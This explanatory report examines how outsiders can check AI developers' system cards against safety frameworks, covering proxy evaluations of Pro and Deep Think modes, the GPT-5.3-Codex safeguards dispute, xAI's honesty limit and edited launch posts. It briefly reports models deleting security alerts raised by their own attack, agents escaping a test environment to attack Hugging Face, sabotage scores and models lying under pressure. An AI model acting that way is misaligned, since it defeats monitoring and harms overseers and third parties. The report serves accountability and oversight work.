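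The same gap appeared when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, because the only system card was for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) reported the gap and argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk ("SOTA" means state of the art). It cited OpenAI's own list of capability scores, in which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

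The researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous questions also applied to it. They allowed that OpenAI might have tested the system privately, but offered to bet "significant money" that its tests were less thorough than those for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though they had no internal evidence for this.

Commenters soon pointed out that Pro was probably not a separate model. One believed that it used the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as the Thinking version, with added software that generated several lines of reasoning and picked the best. OpenAI had said the same about o3-pro in 2025. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that it had not rerun the safety tests for the Pro setting because gpt-5-thinking's results were "strong proxies."

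The authors put a prominent correction at the top of the post. They acknowledged that Pro was probably "just fancy scaffolding" on the Thinking model, that cards had been missing since at least o3-pro, and that others had raised the matter before them. One was Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who had argued that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would hardly differ, it "should just say that".

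The correction refutes the claim that OpenAI had released an unexamined model, but a narrower complaint remains. OpenAI tested GPT-5's Pro setting on biology because the extra computation could raise some scores and the model was already near the High threshold. The authors could not establish whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same testing or had received it privately.

In the introduction to its April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) says it usually treats GPT-5.5's safety results as covering GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". Readers can now learn from the introduction how the card covers Pro, but OpenAI still decides when the setting matters enough to test separately.

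### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's equivalent of Pro is Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on hard problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* documented the previous generation of the mode. When Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it gave safety testers access to Deep Think before subscribers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers the mode in two sentences, which report that safety tests with Deep Think gave results "consistent with" those for the ordinary model.

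On February 12, 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think to its top-tier subscribers and selected researchers and companies. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, coding, physics and chemistry, but no safety tests. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, publicly asked whether he had missed the system card.

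The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". It still did not accept that its safety framework required them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

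A week later, on February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google's statement that the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted the week before in Deep Think. Mowshowitz concluded that the upgraded mode had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. Gallagher writes more cautiously that users "appear" to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. If they are right, Google's first reply was wrong about the fact its proxy depended on.

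Outsiders already had reason to doubt that reply because of the benchmark scores. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that in November a preview of Deep Think on Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, at about 100 times the ordinary model's cost. Deep Think therefore added about 14 points to the old model's score, while the February gain was 53.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 77.1% without Deep Think. On those figures, about 46 of the 53.5 points came from the new model and only 7.5 from Deep Think.

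Better engineering could have produced part of such a jump on the old model, so the scores were a reason to ask whether the model had changed but did not prove that it had. They also measured puzzle-solving ability, but on MMMU-Pro, which combines images and text, the upgraded mode scored 81.5% against Gemini 3 Pro's 81.0%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

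Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google found that the model had not reached any of the critical capability levels, the thresholds in its framework. These results fit Google's second reply, since the company may have had them before February 12 and published them late. The card gives no dates for the tests, so outsiders can confirm only a seven-day gap in reporting.

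### When a proxy evaluation is enough

The best argument for a proxy is that a setting that gives a model more computation doesn't add to its knowledge. Anyone with access to the ordinary version can ask it the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer. If the ordinary version is safe to sell to a determined attacker who does that, the packaged version should be safe too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly argued that developers should measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation and good supporting software. If they did, he argued, releasing a mode like Deep Think probably wouldn't change the risk much.

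Brown's argument holds only if developers tested the ordinary model that way, and he noted that most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before extra computation at answer time was so effective. Mowshowitz argued that if Google's software was no better than what outsiders could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software when it released the model. If the software was much better, the new mode needed its own tests. He added that packaging also matters, because a subscriber gets a working system without having to design one.

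A simple calculation shows where extra computation is likely to change the risk. If a model solves a task with probability p on each of n independent attempts, and the system can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and 20 attempts, that is about 64%. If the system instead picks an answer at random, the chance stays at 5%. Extra attempts should therefore help most where answers are quick to check, as when a program can test an attack by running it on a test machine, and least where checking takes weeks in a laboratory. Real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

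The published results do not follow this pattern consistently. In cybersecurity, where one would expect a gain, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think was no more capable than without it, even at high levels of computation, and considerably worse after accounting for cost. In biology, GPT-5.5's gain on OpenAI's biochemistry test was about six times as large in the Pro setting as in the ordinary one. The proxy would have understated the Pro gain, although both gains were far below OpenAI's trigger for further investigation. Google judged the risks of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think separately. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google was still assessing whether the mode could help with weapons of mass destruction when it released the mode, and took precautions in the meantime.

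Whether a proxy is good enough depends on how close the tested model is to a threshold. Even a sixfold error in the measured gain may not matter if the model is far below the threshold, but a small gain can change which safeguards the developer must apply if the model is just below it. OpenAI used this reasoning for GPT-5 when it tested Pro on biology, and it rated the model High in both settings.

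The most useful missing results for GPT-5.4 Pro may be in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI argued from low scores that its models were below the High threshold. OpenAI has not published a Pro result there, which could have supported or weakened that argument. Biology results may be less useful because OpenAI already treated its leading models as High in that area.

A report on a related system is a much weaker proxy when the two systems have different weights. Google told Fortune in April 2025 that it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out fine-tuned versions, which are trained further for work such as coding or cybersecurity and can behave very differently from the original model. Someone making a list of releases should therefore record whether an uncovered system has different weights or only a different setting. Customers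 cannot see the weights, so for most products the only evidence is what the developer says, and in February 2026 what Google said about Deep Think was apparently wrong.

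## Checking reports against the developer's own safety framework

In a safety framework, a developer promises to test and protect its future models in certain ways, so readers can check each new system card against those promises. Developers find this check hard to dismiss because they wrote the standard. They can still reject a critic's reading of it, as OpenAI did in February 2026 over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

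### Turning a framework into a checklist

The reader starts with the version of the framework in force on the day the model was released and picks out the clauses that can be checked against the system card. These clauses specify the models covered, the tests the developer will run, the threshold that applies, or the safeguard that a model over the threshold must have. The reader records each clause beside the sentence in the card that addresses it and marks any clause the card does not address.

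Much of a framework can't be used to check a report. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) includes promises that no system card could contradict, such as contributing to better cyberdefence policies. OpenAI also describes the safeguards in the appendix as illustrations, not a checklist, so a missing one breaks no promise. Other clauses leave the decision to OpenAI. For instance, it will have outsiders attack its safeguards if it judges that a release warrants this and good testers are available.

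The table compares some of the remaining clauses with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions.

| Clause in the framework | Answer in the card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish capability evaluations for each tracked category | Four tests in biology, three in cybersecurity (plus outside tests), two in AI self-improvement | Answered |
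| Test a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons | Refusals of 8.3% on one biology quiz and under 4% on the other tests | Partly answered |
| For a High model: strong security controls | General description that names an earlier product | Partly answered |
| For a model rated High in cybersecurity: safeguards against misuse before external release | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account bans, identity checks for some users | Answered |
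| For a model rated High in cybersecurity: safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that OpenAI calls inadequate for this purpose, and a note that the clause does not apply | Disputed |

The second row shows how a developer can meet the purpose of a clause without meeting its wording. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 8.3% of the questions on the biology quiz, which a strict reader would not call negligible. But OpenAI counts such responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so refusals can't hide an ability.

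The security passage refers to the weights of ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025. OpenAI probably copied the passage from an earlier card. The same controls may well protect the new model, but a reader can't confirm that from the passage.

The misuse row also relies on tests of earlier models as a proxy. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the automated reviewer that blocks dangerous cyber content, using models from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI discloses this and thinks a newer model would probably not change the results significantly.

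A developer may have kept a commitment in its safety framework even if the system card doesn't address it. OpenAI's framework lets it redact or summarise results, and OpenAI calls the card's account of its cyber safeguards a public summary of an internal report. Outsiders can therefore usually allege only that the card doesn't address the commitment. The GPT-5.3-Codex card is unusual because OpenAI wrote in it that one safeguard fell short.

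### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was more cautious in the card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, because the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber benchmarks. The model completed 80% of the cyber range scenarios, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

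OpenAI's framework lists those safeguards in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The disputed entry requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside the company, with no other condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass its sandboxes and monitoring could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine its ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

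Near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but that its monitors reviewed activity only afterward and so could not stop harm as it happened. It said this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It also had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy evaluations such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

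In a note that followed, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in a later version.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group said the model had crossed the threshold but the safeguards did not appear to be in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The group said OpenAI should have fixed the framework's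 wording before the release if it really was unclear.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the company's panel for such decisions. Fortune changed its headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim.

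Other outsiders agreed with the Midas Project that the clause was not ambiguous. They included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, according to Gallagher, who wrote on the Midas Project's behalf. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and accused OpenAI of blaming the text instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

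The critics have the better reading of the disputed entry. The entries beside it state their own limits, such as misuse safeguards that apply "for external deployment". If OpenAI had wanted to limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, it could have said so there. OpenAI's reading does have some basis, because OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy.

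Another part of the framework can support either side. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists as a "potential response" that a model with High capability in any tracked category should have a misalignment safeguards report. If that applied to every High model, OpenAI would have needed such reports since 2025, when it began treating its models as High in biology. This broad reading is therefore less likely, unless OpenAI had been breaking its own rule for months.

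OpenAI could have met the clause even on the critics' reading, so the argument over wording matters less than it seems. The framework's appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims that can show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient. The suggested evidence is long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model can't act on its own in the way OpenAI fears. On both readings, OpenAI's case depends on how well it had established that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

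The card contains evidence on both sides. The model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark run by Irregular, an outside security firm, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. It also failed the hardest scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one range scenario, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts its own attack had set off, and then completed the task. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model's later attempts to do the same failed.

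Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 on tasks with instructions to sabotage another model, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that gains like these may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. But the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived users unprompted.

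OpenAI named TerminalBench as a proxy for autonomy but gave neither a score nor a cut-off in the card, so readers can't check a result on which its defence partly rests. It also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but treated autonomy as absent because it had seen no evidence of it, although it admitted it had no robust way to look for it. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the safeguards would have been due on its own reading of the framework too.

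OpenAI described the shortfall in monitoring in the card, so that part of the allegation is confirmed. Whether the shortfall broke the framework, and so the law, remains disputed. Critics could make the case only because OpenAI had rated the model cautiously and written openly about the gap. A developer that had rated the model just below High would not have triggered any clause.

### SB 53 enforcement so far

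The Midas Project could not take its complaint to court. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns, but it gives no private right to sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, whose office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new AI ones, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

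In a legal case over GPT-5.3-Codex, SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could help OpenAI defend its claim that it complied. The exemption would not determine whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which is a separate duty.

The same clause became an issue again in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use. The agents got around the technical limits on their activity, which is close to what the clause was written to prevent. But the attack involved newer, experimental models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

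California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

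The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Some of the allegations resemble the Midas Project's. The state claims that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and that its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. If a court accepts that argument, a developer's safety promises could be enforceable as statements to the public, even if the developer has not breached SB 53.

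OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the large AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also said it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As of mid-November, he had announced no decision on GPT-5.3-Codex.

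In August, OpenAI urged California to tighten its law by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the change might be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. A legal duty to monitor would clearly help outside readers because it would not depend on how OpenAI interprets a column in its own table.

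### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains a clause that is much easier to check. It uses MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to contradict that belief. According to Gallagher, xAI's rule was that it could not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the test.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a confirmed score of 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. MASK consists of conversational questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model behaves while it edits software, so xAI could reasonably argue for a different test. But if it wanted to exempt coding models, it should have put the exemption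 in the framework before it had a model that needed one.

Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate" of 49%, "just below the threshold", but xAI's card for Grok 4.1 lists 49% as the dishonesty rate, which is one percentage point under the limit. A model that is honest 49% of the time could be lying as much as 51% of the time, which would put it over the limit. The error is small, but a reader who repeated it could wrongly accuse xAI of a breach.

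A margin of one point is also weak evidence. If a test has 1,000 questions and a model lies on about half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 51% would therefore score 49% or less about one time in ten. xAI complied with its rule as written with Grok 4.1, but the rule includes no safety margin, and a second run might have given the opposite result.

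### Frameworks that change

A card may satisfy the current framework only because the developer removed a clause that the card would have failed. The check therefore includes comparing versions of the framework, and the developer's own list of changes is not a reliable substitute.

OpenAI promised in its first framework, from December 2023, to test versions of a model fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular kind of misuse in question, to find out what the model could do in the worst case. In the second version, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to adapt testing to the access that attackers will have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It no longer requires such tests for models whose weights stay private.

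None of the twelve items in the second version's change log mentions this change. In the closest one, OpenAI says it has provided "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will consider a range of techniques, which sounds like an addition. OpenAI disclosed in the same log that it was removing persuasion from the tracked categories and giving less priority to safety drills, so the omission may have been an oversight. Still, a reader who relied on the log would not have learned that OpenAI had weakened the commitment.

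In the framework, OpenAI argues that testing should match what attackers could realistically do, and that faster releases require automated tests that it can run often. A customer cannot retrain a closed model unless the developer sells that service, and OpenAI treats the introduction of fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment. The old rule still had value that this argument does not cover, because further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses, and a thief who stole the weights could do that training. After April 2025, a card without fine-tuned tests no longer left a commitment unmet, even though the same evidence was missing.

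The second version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A checker who finds a missing safeguard should look for this acknowledgement before alleging a breach.

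Anthropic's policy has changed even more. It sorts safeguards into numbered safety levels that become stricter as models become more capable. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise in later versions. Anthropic described its October 2024 rewrite as a more flexible and nuanced approach to managing risk. Flexibility has an advantage, since writing rules for abilities that no model yet has involves a lot of guesswork. But the old promise required Anthropic to set its standards before it had a commercially valuable model to judge by them.

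Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law. Someone checking a Claude card must compare it with both documents, because a breach of the policy may have no legal consequence and the framework, which has legal force, contains little that a card could breach.

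In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained the change by writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. That pressure bears directly on system cards, though Karnofsky did not believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

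Karnofsky's account suggests that checkers should look hardest at a card's claim that a model falls below a threshold. Under a strict framework, this is the most valuable claim to the company, and it often depends on expert judgement as well as scores. His account also implies that weaker promises may have a benefit, since a developer that faces no automatic pause has less reason to understate what its model can do. Its cards would then be more candid, but readers would have fewer commitments to check them against.

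### Who decides whether a clause was broken

Critics who check a report clause by clause can make precise allegations, which developers tend to answer. OpenAI and xAI each gave a specific reason why their rule did not apply, and OpenAI promised to rewrite its clause. But most of these cases become disputes over interpretation, because terms such as "large-scale" and "material" have no agreed measure and both sides can defend their reading. Google's framework, for example, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this wording helped make the case of Gemini 3 Deep Think so hard to settle.

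The developer usually both writes and interprets the rules. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case is covered, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. Employees can report suspected violations, but OpenAI investigates those reports itself. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but both are part of OpenAI. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships, and compares the situation with financial reporting, where a specialist non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors hold American companies to.

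Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to set the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards but objects to letting companies write the standards they must meet. Ball's argument is a weaker defence of how disputes are currently resolved, because an outside body could rule on what OpenAI's clause required without designing any tests, much as a court interprets a contract it did not write.

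## Archived copies and the revision of published pages

A developer can edit a system card or launch post after release, and the developer's website normally shows only the newest text. To check an earlier version, an outsider needs a copy made before the edit. With two dated copies, anyone can show that a figure changed, without knowing how the developer ran the test or having to interpret a promise. If nobody saved the earlier version, the change usually leaves no trace.

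### How to prove that a page changed

Outsiders usually look for earlier versions of a page in the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a digital library that has preserved more than a trillion web pages since 1996. Courts cite its copies, and journalists use them to show that a publisher edited an article, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Each snapshot is timestamped and comes from an organisation with no stake in the dispute, so a developer can't easily claim that a critic invented it.

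A PDF that a reader saved on launch day is weaker evidence than a copy in a public archive, because the reader could have altered it or got the date wrong. A file hash solves part of this problem. It is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string. If the reader publishes the hash on launch day and produces the file a year later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same. The hash is evidence of the date only if someone else saw it at the time.

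A different hash shows only that something in the file changed, which could be a score or a hidden creation date. To find the change, the reader compares the two texts line by line, usually with a program that prints only the lines that differ. For Tern's card, where the reported success rate for bypassing the safeguards fell from 38% to 8%, the program would print the old line with 38% and the new line with 8%. The reader also checks that both copies come from the same address and are in the same language.

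The copies also show that the change happened between the last copy with the old figure and the first copy with the new one. If those two copies are a month apart, the reader can't tell whether the developer made the change an hour after release or four weeks later.

### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

The best-documented case concerns a blog post with long tables of benchmark scores, in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The changes described here are all in that post, not in the system card, which OpenAI published separately.

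In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared the Internet Archive's snapshots of OpenAI's post about Astra. OpenAI published the post shortly after the planned time of 2 pm Eastern, then withdrew it. The company first blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. OpenAI shared the link on X at 3:32 pm and Sam Altman did so at 3:50 pm, but many readers got an error message. Fortune could load the page about an hour later.

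The Archive took its first snapshot of the post at 2:23 pm and its fifth at 3:11 pm, and both listed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. In the sixth, taken at 5:20 pm, that rate and four other metrics had changed. OpenAI therefore edited the figures between 3:11 and 5:20 pm, around the time the public could first read the post.

The table shows the figures at four stages. The "later version" is the text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It is probably later than Forlini's article, because it includes a correction that OpenAI was still considering when Forlini wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are Anthropic models. A dash means Forlini gives no separate figure for that evening.

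| Figure | 2:23 pm, Sep 3 | About 5:20 pm, Sep 3 | Evening, Sep 4 | Later version | Model that looked better after the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% | Sol |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% | Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% | Astra |
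| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – | 57.9% | Astra |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | – | 58.1% | Fable 5.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | – | 56.4% | Opus 5 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Astra's own score on it stayed at 97.6% throughout. ExploitBench (June–August 2026) is OpenAI's own test of whether a model can exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Forlini describes the Terminal-Bench figure only as a coding score, but it matches the Terminal-Bench row of the post.

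OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the supporting software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its "best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which publishes them.

That explanation easily covers a change of 0.2 points in a coding score, but it is harder to judge for the hallucination rate, which fell by 2.2 points, or about half. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about two points on a test of 100 questions, so such a drop would be unremarkable. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and chance would be a poor explanation. Readers can't tell which case applies because OpenAI did not give the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford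 researchers who looked for it in the system card, told Fortune that the card has "barely any details about the evaluation".

The FrontierMath scores moved in large steps because the test is small. All the percentages fit a set of 41 problems, on which 36, 32 and 34 correct answers give 87.8%, 78% and 83%. Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points would then be a difference of four problems. But Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so the change may also have come from copying a different leaderboard entry. OpenAI has not explained the change.

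OpenAI gave two explanations of Sol's ExploitBench score that are hard to reconcile. It told Fortune that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In the later version it restored the 5.5% and added a footnote describing it as an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers on the highest setting would not face. The first explanation implies that 5.5% is the better guide to what customers get, while the second implies that 11.5% is.

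Reuel and Hardy suspected that OpenAI was rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improved, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They pointed out that this is quick to do and helps with marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, since the checkpoint, settings and grading are typically still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a published score.

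The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concluded from Forlini's findings that the pattern "runs mostly one way". This is a fair description of the most prominent changes on launch day. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6, and many people first read the post with those figures in it. But only four of the eight changes in the table favored Astra, and OpenAI later reversed three of those. The lasting changes were 0.2 points for Astra on Terminal-Bench and between one and two points for each of the Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional, a test OpenAI ran on those models itself. A company trying to mislead readers permanently is unlikely to have left the table that way. Careless publishing fits the evidence at least as well, although a company can also gain from favorable figures that last only a day.

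The snapshots show the revisions, and OpenAI acknowledged making fixes, but the allegation that it picked the more flattering runs remains disputed.

Translations and drafts sent to journalists before publication can also preserve different figures. The draft that OpenAI sent to Fortune gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose results depend heavily on the software around the model. The published score was 99.9%. OpenAI called such adjustments between draft and final version normal. The Japanese version of the post gives the older Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on FrontierMath, while the English version gives 87.8%. Readers cannot tell from the two pages which figure came first.

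Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score also shows why two copies may not be enough. A reader who compared the first snapshot with the later version would find 87.8% in both and conclude that nothing had changed.

### A deleted sentence and a deleted page

A revision can also remove text without changing the scores. On February 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) published the system card for GPT-4.5 with the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" at the start of the section on dangerous-capability evaluations. In the card, OpenAI explained that the model did worse than its reasoning models on most of these tests. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the company deleted the line hours later "for reasons unclear".

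The AI newsletter Interconnects also reported the change. According to its post *GPT-4.5*, the public saw the card before the launch video and blog post, and the updated card linked from the blog post no longer had the sentence. The newsletter linked to the original so that readers could check, and argued that the sentence was wrong because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test.

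The deletion is confirmed, but the reason for it is unresolved. The deleted sentence mattered because less than two months later OpenAI made the same claim to explain why it published no safety report on GPT-4.1. OpenAI did publish a full system card for GPT-4.5, so neither the sentence nor its deletion benefited it in that case.

Anyone can preserve a card in this way. A Hugging Face employee uploaded a PDF of the GPT-4.5 card to a public repository, *GPT-4.5-System-Card*, where each upload gets its own identifier. A file name isn't enough to identify the version, so a reader has to open the file and look for the sentence.

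In March 2025 the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed a set of promises from its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency hub, the part of its website about safety practices. These included sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, and that other commitments from that period, on AI-generated sexual abuse images, were still there.

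Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal is confirmed, but whether Anthropic had abandoned the promises is disputed. The original White House text remained available elsewhere, so critics could still hold the company to it. Anthropic now has a page that lists its practices alongside the commitments they relate to, such as those from the Seoul summit.

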